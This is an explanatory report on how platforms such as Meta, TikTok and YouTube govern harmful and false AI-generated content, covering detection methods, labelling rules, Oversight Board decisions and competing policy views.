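# How social media platforms govern harmful and false AI-generated content

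## How platforms handle a post, and what AI changes

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube decide which uploads stay online, how many people see them and which accounts earn money from them. Each platform sets out its rules in a content policy. Since chatbots and image generators reached consumers in 2022, platforms have had to apply those rules to a growing volume of AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that someone made or substantially altered with generative AI. Much of it is harmless, but people also use these tools to make fake nude pictures of real people, cloned voices for scams and convincing footage of events that never happened. Platforms, researchers and governments disagree about whether such posts need separate rules.

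### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a realistic AI video of a river flooding a town. The flood never happened, and the user doesn't disclose that AI made the video. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes what happens to an upload on that platform.

Before the video goes live, models called classifiers examine its picture, sound and caption to estimate whether it breaks a rule or came from AI. Other software compares the upload with material TikTok has already removed. For child sexual abuse material, this includes hash matching, which reduces the file to a compact fingerprint and looks for it on lists of known banned images. TikTok also reads Content Credentials, signed metadata that record how a file was produced, and uses them to add an AI label to some posts, telling viewers that AI made or altered what they see.

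If the software finds nothing, the video goes up. If it finds a clear violation, such as nudity, it removes the video without human review, and doubtful cases go to a moderator. Meta (2022) says two systems handle this step on Facebook and Instagram. One predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and the other then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer.

The flood video would probably get through. It contains no nudity or gore, no earlier copy exists to match it against, and no scan of the file can show what happened in the town. Meta is fairly open about this weakness. Its software can catch the same item millions of times, but it struggles with differences that people see easily. Meta's example is a false health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true.

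Platforms can place a reach limit on a post, which leaves it available but keeps it out of recommendations or ranks it lower. TikTok, for example, applies additional standards to its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos, and a clip can be ineligible for the feed but stay on the platform. TikTok's grounds for limiting reach include misinformation and unoriginal content.

If the flood video still spreads, a human may see it. Users can report it, and TikTok's systems may send videos with many views to moderators for another review. Moderators who specialise in misinformation can then consult a store of earlier fact-checks or ask an outside fact-checker. But there are few reviewers for the number of posts. Meta has over 15,000 for Facebook and Instagram, where, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), people post billions of items a day. Meta's *How technology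 helps prioritize review* (2022) says reviewers first see posts that could lead to harm offline and violating posts that are going viral. Even a post that a user reports may not reach a human, because Meta lets software settle the reports it can analyse by itself.

That share is likely to grow. Meta announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), with systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. Staff still write the rules and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

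Appeal is the last stage. TikTok notifies users when it removes a post, gives a reason and lets them contest it. The account also gets a strike, which expires after 90 days, and enough strikes within one policy area can bring a permanent ban. In a single quarter, according to figures reported by ITWeb, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, with automation accounting for 152.5 million of them. It later reinstated 8.36 million of the removed videos, or roughly one in 21. The true number of mistakes is presumably higher, because not everyone appeals and some valid appeals fail. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok penalised a video in which the British fact-checking charity exposed misinformation, then rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. TikTok conceded a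 moderation error only after the charity had published its complaint.

Platforms can do more than remove a post. Meta groups its options into "remove, reduce and inform". The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law for online platforms, defines content moderation to include demotion, demonetisation, removal and account suspension (*Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* of Prighter's online copy). So a platform could take the flood video down, put an AI label on it, limit its reach, stop it from earning money or suspend the account behind it. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must give the user a specific statement of reasons (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

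### What cheap generation changes

*The Generative AI Paradox* acknowledges that fraud and propaganda predate AI, but argues that AI has changed the economics because work that once took a video editor or a voice actor now takes a prompt. Trust and safety specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reported more volume and faster production in every field they worked in. Cheaper production affects different problems in different ways, and four are worth considering separately.

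An intimate deepfake is a sexual or nude AI-made image of a real person, made or shared without consent. AI adds to the harm mainly by making these images cheap and easy to produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the tools are free or cheap, require no technical skill and leave the user anonymous, so anyone with a photograph of a classmate or colleague can make one. Better realism matters less, because the humiliation doesn't depend on viewers being fooled. That report makes this point about child sexual abuse material, which is harmful even when everybody knows that AI produced it. Hash matching also works less well than it did, because a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. Once someone adds its fingerprint, software can catch copies as it does with photographs.

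AI makes impersonation scams more convincing as well as cheaper. Scammers already use cloned voices and faces to pose as executives or relatives and ask for money, and in one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) adds that attackers can now keep generating until a fake "looks right" for its audience. But scammers still have to reach the victim and collect the money, which leaves traces a platform can check without knowing whether a face is real. Meta's software caught one fake sports shop because a genuine logo appeared next to implausibly low prices and a suspicious web address. Victim reports are a weaker safeguard because many victims are too embarrassed to come forward.

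For false depictions of events, such as the flood video, the main change is that people can now make footage of something that never happened. Previously a hoaxer had to find an old clip and lie about where it came from. In a similar real case, during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook user posted 23 seconds of damaged buildings with the words "Live now - Haifa". It appeared to be a video that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. Meta found no breach of its misinformation policy and left the post up, according to its *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, then took the case. The old methods are still in use. Before the Philippine midterm elections of 2025, Vera Files found that simple manipulations still outnumbered AI fakes. EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, reported a record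 share of AI material in its members' articles, but that record was only 16%.

Mass-produced, low-quality AI content, which critics call "AI slop", is a problem because of its volume, though a single post may break no rule. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that synthetic posts will saturate feeds and crowd out authentic voices, a harm that moderators can't see when they review one post at a time. The motive, as with older kinds of spam, is usually money. During the 2026 World Cup, fact-checkers in several countries flagged a wave of unlabelled AI images of hypersexualised female football fans. In a summary, EU DisinfoLab names the platforms' own payment schemes as the main driver.

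A rule that suits one of these problems can be useless against another. Four invented posts make that easy to test:

- The flood video: realistic, false and undisclosed, with no identifiable victim.
- The intimate deepfake: a user runs a private person's holiday photograph through an app that removes clothing, and posts the result. An AI label would help the person in it very little.
- The investment advert: a politician's cloned face and voice recommend a fraudulent scheme. The advertiser pays the platform to show it, so the platform earns money from the scam.
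- The satire: an AI clip of a prime minister losing a budget debate to a talking pigeon. Nobody could mistake it for a recording, and any rule that suppresses it has a cost.

### The written rules of 40 platforms

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of platforms' rules. The researchers took 20 platforms from an earlier study of content moderation and 20 more from a ranking of the 1,000 most visited websites, keeping those that offered an English service and let users create, share and discuss content. The sample includes Facebook, TikTok, Pornhub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each platform, the researchers collected policy pages, help pages and company announcements, searched for further pages about AI, and ran a scraper that followed links from those pages and gathered 2,518 pages. Two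 researchers then checked these for relevance and kept 431 passages from 361 pages.

Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues sorted these into six approaches, and most platforms combine several.

| Approach | Platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the existing content policy to AI-generated content | 25 | SoundCloud's ban on impersonation covers impersonation with AI |
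| Require disclosure or add AI labels | 18 | YouTube requires disclosure of realistic AI content |
| Give users information and controls | 17 | Pixiv, an art site, lets users hide AI works in search results |
| Control the output of built-in generators | 14 | TikTok adds Content Credentials to clips from its own AI tool |
| Restrict income from AI-generated content | 6 | Medium, a blogging site, keeps AI writing out of its paid programme |
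| Restrict the posting or sharing of AI-generated content | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers |

Of the 40 platforms, 17 had a built-in generator, which is an AI image, video or chat tool offered inside the platform's own service. The two rarest approaches are found mostly on sites for creative work and shared knowledge, where concerns about AI content are more about authorship and quality than danger. The largest platforms mainly extended their old rules and added labels. Platforms also differed on what counts as AI content. TikTok's definition covers anything that AI generated or modified, while Pixiv's covers only works in which AI did all or most of the production.

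The 13 platforms without explicit AI rules are three pornography sites (Eporner, Erome and XVideos), three blogging and newsletter services (Tumblr, LiveJournal and Substack), two interest-based communities (Goodreads and Steam Community), and Bluesky, Imgur, Fandom, ResearchGate and TradingView. The lack of explicit rules on the pornography sites is concerning because 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. All 13 platforms' general rules still apply to AI-generated content, and the scraper may have missed some pages, such as PDF files.

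The counts describe companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and they date from April to June 2025, before the rule changes of 2026. These policies change quickly. When Miguel (2023) compared five large platforms for EU DisinfoLab, only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence in their policies on disinformation. The latest change came on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Meta now limits the reach of realistic AI images, video and audio when it detects that they lack a required label. Meta also stops recommending accounts that keep offending to new audiences. The rule covers the flood video but not the satire, because the satire is obviously unreal.

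### Five views and the facts that divide them

Almost everyone would take down the intimate deepfake. People disagree more about the other three posts and about what a platform should do before anyone uploads anything.

Some people think platforms should judge posts by their harm, regardless of how they were made. On this view, the investment advert must go because it is a fraud, and would have to go even if an actor had played the politician. Others would leave most AI-generated content online but label it. A third group objects to what platforms promote and pay for, and would limit the reach and income of AI-made posts. A fourth would act before anything is posted, by putting controls on the built-in generators that produce some of the material. A fifth thinks companies won't do enough voluntarily and wants the law to impose duties on them. Opponents expect such duties to make platforms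 remove lawful speech.

This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on things researchers can measure. The case for limiting reach and income is stronger if harmful and false AI material makes up a large part of what people see. Labelling works only if platforms label what they promise to label and the labels change what people believe and share. Judging posts by harm is enough only if platforms remove intimate deepfakes and scam adverts before most of the damage is done. The argument for legal duties relies heavily on the claim that platforms don't do this.

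## The case for judging posts by their harm, not by how they were made

The first view is that platforms should decide what to remove using their ordinary rules on fraud, harassment, sexual abuse and election interference, and should never remove a post only because AI made it. Most of the platforms that Gao and colleagues surveyed already have written policies that roughly follow this approach.

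### Why the tool is a poor guide

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden. In the original footage, Biden places an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she told him to put it, and kisses her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to grope her, and the caption called him a paedophile. Anyone with basic editing software could have made the clip. A Meta rule from 2020 banned manipulated video only if AI had produced it and it showed people saying words they hadn't said. The clip met neither condition, so Meta left it up.

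The Oversight Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, but thought the rule made little sense. Experts it consulted broadly agreed that edits made without AI are common and not necessarily less misleading. The Biden clip is weak evidence for this, because the Board also thought the loop was too obvious to fool the average viewer. A better example of a misleading edit made without AI comes from March 2025, after the arrest of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. Somebody added chants of "Duterte" and the caption "Netherland" to footage of a protest in Serbia, and passed it off as a rally for him near the international court that held him. According to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the post got about 100,000 views, and several similar videos went viral.

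A ban on AI-generated posts would also remove many harmless ones, since people use the same generators for birthday greetings and product photos as for scams. It would remove satire too, unless the rule made an exception, as Meta's 2020 rule did. But then someone has to decide whether a post is satire, and knowing that AI made it doesn't help with that.

Moderators who judge posts by their harm often don't need to determine how a post was made. In its recent cases, the Board often writes only that a video "appears to be" or is "reportedly" AI-generated. It can still rule on the video, because a hateful or sexually abusive video breaks the rules whether or not AI was used to make it.

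The Board also argues from international human rights law, under which falsehood alone can't justify removing speech. A restriction needs a clear rule and a legitimate aim, and it has to be the least intrusive measure that would work. These standards bind governments, but Meta has committed itself to UN principles on business and human rights, and the Board applies the same standards to the company. So if a label protects viewers well enough, Meta shouldn't remove the post. A label can only protect viewers if it is applied and they notice it.

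### How Meta stopped removing posts for being fake

In its Biden decision of February 2024, the Oversight Board called Meta's policy incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". It asked Meta to cover audio, and faked actions as well as faked speech, regardless of the tool used. It also asked Meta to define the harms the rule was meant to prevent, and to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. Meta agreed to all three changes, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*.

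In July 2024, Meta stopped removing posts solely for breaking its manipulated-video rule. It could still remove them under other rules, including those against voter interference, bullying, harassment, violence and incitement (EU DisinfoLab, 2024). Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, compared old versions of the rules and found that Meta had shortened the section on manipulated media and moved it from the heading for misinformation it removes to the one for content it labels. The new rule could also cover misleading edits made without AI, but its strongest penalty for an ordinary post was a label.

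Meta removes posts for being false only on narrow grounds. It removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, or that interferes with voting or a census, for example by giving a false polling place. It also removes promotions of miracle cures in some circumstances. For most other political falsehoods, it relies on labels and fact-checks.

Meta's strongest label, "High-Risk", is for realistic, digitally created or altered media that creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter. A "High-Risk AI" version is for such media with reliable signs of AI. When the Board examined these labels in the Duterte case, neither reduced a post's reach, though users who tried to reshare the post saw a warning. Meta applied the labels only after staff had escalated a post to an internal team, and told the Board that it used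 them sparingly, mainly close to a critical event such as an election.

Meta has used fact-checking to limit the spread of false posts that break no specific rule. Outside organisations rate viral posts, and a rating of "false" can lead Meta to demote a post, stop recommending it and reject it as an advert. In January 2025 Meta decided to end this programme in the United States, where its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Community Notes, which users write, replaced it. The programme continues elsewhere, so a fact-checker's rating can still lead Meta to demote a false post in Manila or Prague, but no longer in the United States.

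### What the Oversight Board has asked for since

The Board's decisions of 2025 and 2026 test the policy on actual posts.

| Post | Meta's first response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo in a promotion (2025) | Left the post up after a fraud report | Meta removed it as fraud once the Board took the case |
| Serbian protest presented as a pro-Duterte rally (2025) | Left it up, with temporary demotion outside the US | It could stay, but needed a High-Risk label |
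| AI video of destruction in Haifa (March 2026) | Left it up without a label | It fell short of removal, but needed a High-Risk AI label |
| Sexualised video impersonating a private woman (2026) | Left it up and later limited it to adults | The Board ordered removal as intimate imagery shared without consent |
| Fake remarks by a Scottish councillor (September 2026) | Left it up without a label | The Board ordered removal as hate speech |
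| Altered interview with a Muslim health campaigner (September 2026) | Left it up | The Board ordered removal as bullying |

In these cases, the Board never ordered a video removed for being false, which can lead to odd results. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake of a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported it and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority of the Board found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crime, which breaks Meta's hate speech rules, and it came down for that reason. But the majority didn't think misinformation alone would have justified removal, and the bullying rules didn't require it either, because they protect elected officials less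 than private people. If the video had misrepresented the councillor's views on council tax instead, it would probably have stayed up with a label.

Meta's defence was that the video was satire inverting the councillor's public position, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). Some Board members also saw it as familiar political satire and wanted only a milder AI label. That reading is generous, because the video's main visible flaw was a slight mismatch between the sound and her face. Satire is a good reason not to ban a technique, but platforms can also use it as an excuse to leave a convincing fake unlabelled.

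Intimate images raise a different problem for judging posts by their harm. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned a post that showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's rule on intimate imagery has three conditions: the image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, the person is nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and something indicates that the person didn't consent. A vengeful caption or a report from the woman herself would meet the third condition. Meta doesn't count a friend's report because it says it can't verify such reports at scale and might remove images that consenting adults had chosen to share. The woman had closed her account, and because she hadn't reported the video, Meta said it had no indication that she was a real person.

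The Board answered that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default and that Meta should treat it as a sign that consent is missing. It also asked Meta to let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them. The use of AI therefore matters here as evidence of harm. A moderator can't tell from a real photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, but a sexualised fake of a real person suggests that she didn't. Someone who judges posts by their harm can accept this unless they insist that the use of AI is always irrelevant.

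The campaigner's case could change the rules more. The original footage was a news interview about women's health education. In the altered version, the young woman claims an official health role, exercises, and gives dietary advice while eating junk food. *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that Meta's rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" didn't cover fabricated conduct. The Board disagreed with the outcome and asked Meta to extend the definition to deepfakes that show private people saying or doing things they didn't. This would in effect restore part of the rule Meta gave up in 2024, but only for private people.

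The Board has also become keener on rules specific to AI. After the Haifa case it asked for a separate policy on AI-generated content, much more frequent high-risk labels and a clear explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose AI use. In September 2026 it called Meta's safeguards "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, counts 12 recommendations across the two September cases, including lower ranking for high-risk posts and tougher sanctions for repeat offenders. Two years earlier the Board had said that Meta shouldn't treat deepfakes differently from other edits. It still largely holds that view on removing posts, but no longer on lesser measures such as labels.

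### Where other platforms set the threshold

X, YouTube and TikTok set different limits on doctored media in mid-2024, and may have revised them since. YouTube removed doctored media if it misled viewers and also posed a serious risk of grave harm. X also required deception and a likely consequence, but that consequence could be widespread confusion about a public issue. Neither rule required the post to involve a public figure or a crisis.

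TikTok relied more on a list of subjects. It banned misleading AI-generated or edited media that showed a fake crisis event, imitated an authoritative source such as a news organisation, or put a public figure in certain false situations, such as endorsing a product. Under that rule, TikTok would have to remove the Haifa video as a fake crisis event, whereas on Facebook it fell below the threshold for removal. TikTok's list is easier to apply because moderators don't have to predict harm, but it can also ban a fake that would have done none.

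Reddit leaves more to its users. Its site-wide rules ban deceptive impersonation, including deepfakes, but allow satire. Volunteer moderators then write further rules for each community, so a forum for illustrators can ban AI pictures while another forum is devoted to sharing them. This is compatible with judging posts by their harm, because the illustrators are mostly deciding what their forum is about, and the poster can go elsewhere on the site. But if a community's moderators tolerate a fake of someone, that person has to rely on the site-wide rules.

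### A fake death and a miracle cure

Čejková describes a Czech case from 2026 in which a Facebook video began with an AI-made news report. In it, a real television anchor appeared to announce that a prominent cardiologist had died after someone pushed him under a metro train. The supposed footage of his death came from an unrelated incident in New York. An AI version of the cardiologist then accused doctors and pharmacists of keeping patients ill and promoted a cure said to clean the blood vessels. Demagog, a fact-checking project that works with Meta, checked and flagged the video, and the original post eventually came down.

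Almost everything in the video was fake, but Meta has no general rule against inventing a news report or somebody's death. Čejková thinks the post probably came down because Meta removes promotions of miracle cures and health misinformation that risks physical harm. If so, Meta removed it for promoting a false cure, the oldest trick in the video. Meta might have removed it sooner under its old manipulated-video rule, since the video used AI to make people appear to say things they never said.

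After the removal, the profile that posted the video was soon active again and spreading conspiratorial material. Čejková argues that platforms need stronger obligations to deal with repeat offenders, and that labels leave too much of the checking to users.

### False posts that break no rule

The main objection to judging posts by their harm is that a post can be false, realistic and popular without breaking any specific rule. Without the cure, the rest of the Czech video might well have stayed up. The Haifa video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. Even after the Board took the case, Meta maintained that the post posed no risk of imminent physical harm and didn't need a label. The Board agreed that the post posed no such risk but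 said it needed a label.

Critics can also say that imminent physical harm is the wrong test. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* describes the consequences of wartime deepfakes as destructive and lasting. During crises in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, some people presented AI fakes as genuine while others dismissed genuine material as fabricated. No single post causes the resulting distrust, so a moderator who looks for harm one post at a time is unlikely to find it.

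Defenders can reasonably reply that to remove posts for being false, Meta would have to know what is true, quickly and in every country where it operates. Meta concedes in its misinformation policy that "we don't have perfect access to information". Rules about behaviour also sometimes work where rules about content don't. When the Board asked about the accounts behind the Haifa video, Meta investigated and disabled three of them for engagement abuse and inauthenticity. The page and the video came down too. The page had been eligible to earn money from Meta, so the investigation probably did more good than labelling one video would have.

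But the reply assumes that Meta takes milder action against false posts below the threshold for removal, and in these cases it did very little. Meta found the abusive accounts only after the Board asked questions. The Duterte post sat in a queue too long for the fact-checkers to clear, and Meta's software didn't match it to similar videos they had already rated false, because of an extra song in the background. The Board picks a small number of difficult cases, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. Still, one minority on the Board concluded in the councillor's case that Meta should have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice. That conclusion is reasonable, and the argument for it gets stronger the less often Meta uses its milder measures.

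### The four test posts

The intimate deepfake is the easiest to judge. Meta bans realistic nudity whether or not the person consented, and it has a separate rule against putting a real person's face on a sexually explicit body. If the app had left the victim in her underwear, the outcome would be less certain. Moderators might wait for her to report the image, as they did with the woman on Instagram.

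Platforms have to remove the investment advert as fraud, but Meta was slow to act in the closest precedent, the Ronaldo deepfake. The Oversight Board says that the post got over 600,000 views and that Meta didn't prioritise a user's report of fraud. Meta disabled the paid advert but left the original post up until the Board intervened. A rule specific to AI would have added nothing, because the existing fraud rule already covered the post.

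The flood video is a difficult case. Facebook would probably leave it up unless it put people in immediate danger, such as by sending them onto an unsafe evacuation route. The Board's reasoning implies that it should carry a High Risk AI label if it misleads people about an important event. Meta would also limit the video's reach if it detected that a required label was missing, under the penalties Harrison Dupré reported at the start of December 2026. TikTok would have removed the video as a fake natural disaster under the 2024 wording of its rules.

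A platform that judges posts by their harm would leave up an AI-generated picture of the prime minister and a pigeon. The picture doesn't deceive or defraud anyone, and a moderator can see that without knowing which program made it.

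## The case for labelling AI-made posts

People who favour labelling would leave the flood video up and tell viewers that AI made it. They think platforms have a duty to disclose this whenever a post could pass for a genuine recording, and that most people can then judge the post for themselves.

### What viewers are owed

Instagram tightened its labelling rules on 2 December 2026, arguing that when people come across something that seems real, "they want to know whether it was made with AI" (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, thinks platforms should label AI content rather than filter it, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*. Users see a notice but cannot choose to hide AI posts. In a post at the end of 2025, Mosseri had warned that "authenticity is fast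 becoming a scarce resource", Net Influencer reported.

A platform can label the flood video without knowing whether the town flooded, which it would need to know to remove the video as false. It only has to know how the video was made, and software can sometimes read that from the file. A label is also less restrictive than removal, which fits the Oversight Board's argument that Meta should choose the least intrusive restriction that works. In March 2026 the Board asked Meta to do more about deceptive AI content "so that users can distinguish between what is real and fake", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

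Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label in a statement to PetaPixel for *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024). Shoppers can read a nutrition label and still buy the food. But the comparison makes Content Credentials sound a little more reliable than they are, because food manufacturers have to print their ingredients and inspectors can test the food, while someone who uploads a deepfake can often remove the credentials from the file.

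Labels also suit the companies commercially. Meta, Google and TikTok all offer AI generators, and a labelling rule lets them keep hosting what those generators produce. Harrison Dupré describes Meta, which has built its own chatbot into Instagram and Facebook, as trying to deal with harmful deepfakes without restricting AI more generally. The argument for labels could still be right, but the companies' commercial interest gives outsiders a reason to check how well the labels work.

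### Four ways to find out that AI made a post

To judge whether a post is AI-made, a platform can ask the uploader, read a record stored in the file, look for a signal hidden in the picture or sound, or make an estimate from the content. Most large platforms combine several of these methods.

The simplest way to identify AI-made posts is to ask the uploader. YouTube asks creators about AI use in its upload form and labels the video if they answer yes. Disclosure works for any generator and any type of file, and changes to the file don't affect it. It fails when the uploader lies, forgets or doesn't know the rule, or when someone else reposts a labelled clip without saying where it came from. Spotify shows AI credits that artists supply through their record label or distributor, but admits that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used", according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube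 will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

To help people who forget to label AI-made posts, Instagram now shows some creators a notice before they publish if their file contains signs of AI, as Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. The notice won't do much about the flood video if its maker wants people to believe it.

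Content Credentials don't depend on the uploader's honesty to the same extent, because the software that makes the file adds them. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, formed in 2021 when Adobe's project merged with one backed by Microsoft and the BBC. Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a marketing company's guide, describes the system, which works roughly as follows:

1. An image generator saves a picture and writes a block of metadata, called a manifest, into the file. The manifest can record which program made the picture, when, what edits followed and whether AI was involved.
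2. The program signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. The signed data include a fingerprint of the picture, so software can detect later changes to the picture or the record.
3. When someone uploads the file, the platform opens the manifest and looks for an entry about AI. OpenAI and Google write this entry in a standard vocabulary from IPTC, a standards body for the press.
4. If the platform finds the entry, it adds a label. It then usually compresses the picture into its own format and discards the manifest.

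The last step causes a lot of trouble, because someone who downloads the picture from Instagram and posts it elsewhere is posting a file without a record, even if Instagram labelled it correctly. A screenshot also lacks the record, since it is a new file. In 2024, PetaPixel took a screenshot of an image from Meta's own generator and posted it on Instagram. No label appeared, although Meta's visible watermark was still in the picture. Make Influence cites a June 2026 analysis in which RAND, an American think tank, argued that Content Credentials work only if every company from the camera to the screen preserves them, and that this is unrealistic on an open internet.

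Some generators never write a manifest. PetaPixel found that Instagram labelled images from OpenAI's DALL-E and Adobe's Firefly but not images from an online version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

A platform may be unable to read the record even when it arrives intact. IPTC examined the results of a March 2026 labelling audit by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata instead. Instagram and Pinterest found the notice in some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both C2PA and ordinary photo metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will.

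Much of this failure is fixable. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all have seats on C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined them. These companies could agree to read one another's files. That wouldn't help with screenshots, though, or with generators whose makers have no interest in marking their output.

Invisible watermarks are meant for files that have lost their metadata. The generator changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Google says it puts a watermark called SynthID into the output of its AI tools (*Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content*, 2024). Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot or ordinary compression, but enough cropping, shrinking or re-encoding may leave too little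 of it to detect.

A platform also needs the right detector. SynthID does little for a site that can't check for it, and as of September 2024 Meta hadn't disclosed which marking systems it looked for. If a generator adds no watermark, there is none to detect. Researchers are trying to combine the two methods, so that a watermark or image fingerprint could be used to find the lost manifest, but Make Influence describes this as unfinished work that few companies use.

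Classifiers need no help from the uploader or the generator. Developers train a model on real and AI-made examples to detect statistical differences between them. The model scores each upload, and the platform labels those above some threshold. In May 2026 YouTube began applying labels this way when a creator hasn't answered the AI question and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use". Classifiers tend to do worse on output from new generators and on heavily compressed clips, which have lost some of the detail the model relies on. But of the four methods, only a classifier could still catch the flood video if its maker used an unmarked generator and lied about using AI.

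### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. Whether that is good enough to use depends on what share of posts are AI-made, as the results for 10,000 uploads show.

| | If 10% of posts are AI-made | If 1% of posts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Real posts flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
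| Share of flags that are correct | about 83% | about 31% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many real posts that the 2% wrongly flagged outnumber all the AI posts it catches. More generally, if AI posts make up a share *p* of uploads, and the classifier catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *w* of real posts, then the share of flags that are correct is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

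If 1% of posts are AI-made, this classifier would have to cut its wrong flags from one in fifty real posts to about one in a thousand for 90% of its flags to be correct. The platform can get closer to that rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more AI posts. The platform can also use the classifier where AI posts are more common. In July 2026 TikTok said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI spam about politics, money and medicine, according to ChannelX (2026). A flag on such an account is more likely to be correct than the same flag on a random video.

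YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that creators who think YouTube's detection made a mistake can change the disclosure status themselves. They can't do this if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, or if C2PA metadata show that it was entirely AI-generated. These exceptions make sense because a signed record from a generator is much less likely than a classifier's guess to be wrong about a wholly synthetic video. But in other cases a dishonest creator may be able to remove a correct label, and 9to5Google notes that YouTube gave little detail about whether anyone reviews these changes.

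### When platforms require a label and where they put it

YouTube, TikTok and Meta all concentrate on realistic content, and differ more in where they show the label.

| Platform | What the uploader must disclose | Where viewers see the label |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | Below the player on long videos, and over the picture on Shorts |
| TikTok | Realistic AI content | Under the account's username |
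| Instagram and Facebook | Realistic AI video and audio, and since December 2026 images | On the post if AI created it, and in a menu if AI only modified it |

The satire with the pigeon would not need a prominent label on YouTube, which puts disclosures about unrealistic or slightly altered videos in the expanded description. Instagram exempts cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor edits. These exemptions are sensible, because labelling everything made or edited with AI would soon put labels on a large share of ordinary photographs. But uploaders have to decide what counts as realistic, and people who make fakes have an obvious reason to classify their own posts as unrealistic.

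Until December, Meta required users to label a realistic AI video of people at an outdoor market, or a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, but not any image, according to a Meta help page. So a user had to disclose a realistic AI video of a flood but not a realistic AI photograph of the same scene. Meta's software could still label the photograph if it found a signal of AI use in the file.

LinkedIn and Pinterest rely heavily on that kind of signal. IPTC's analysis suggests that LinkedIn reads C2PA manifests but not ordinary IPTC photo metadata, and that Pinterest reads both, except for Google's more complicated manifests. LinkedIn began marking images with a small "Cr" icon in 2024, and Pinterest began labelling them "AI modified" in 2025.

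TikTok tells viewers a bit more than its competitors do. According to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, its labels distinguish between posts that creators disclosed as AI-made, posts made with TikTok's AI tools and posts that its software detected. This is useful because viewers have good reason to trust a creator's disclosure more than automated detection.

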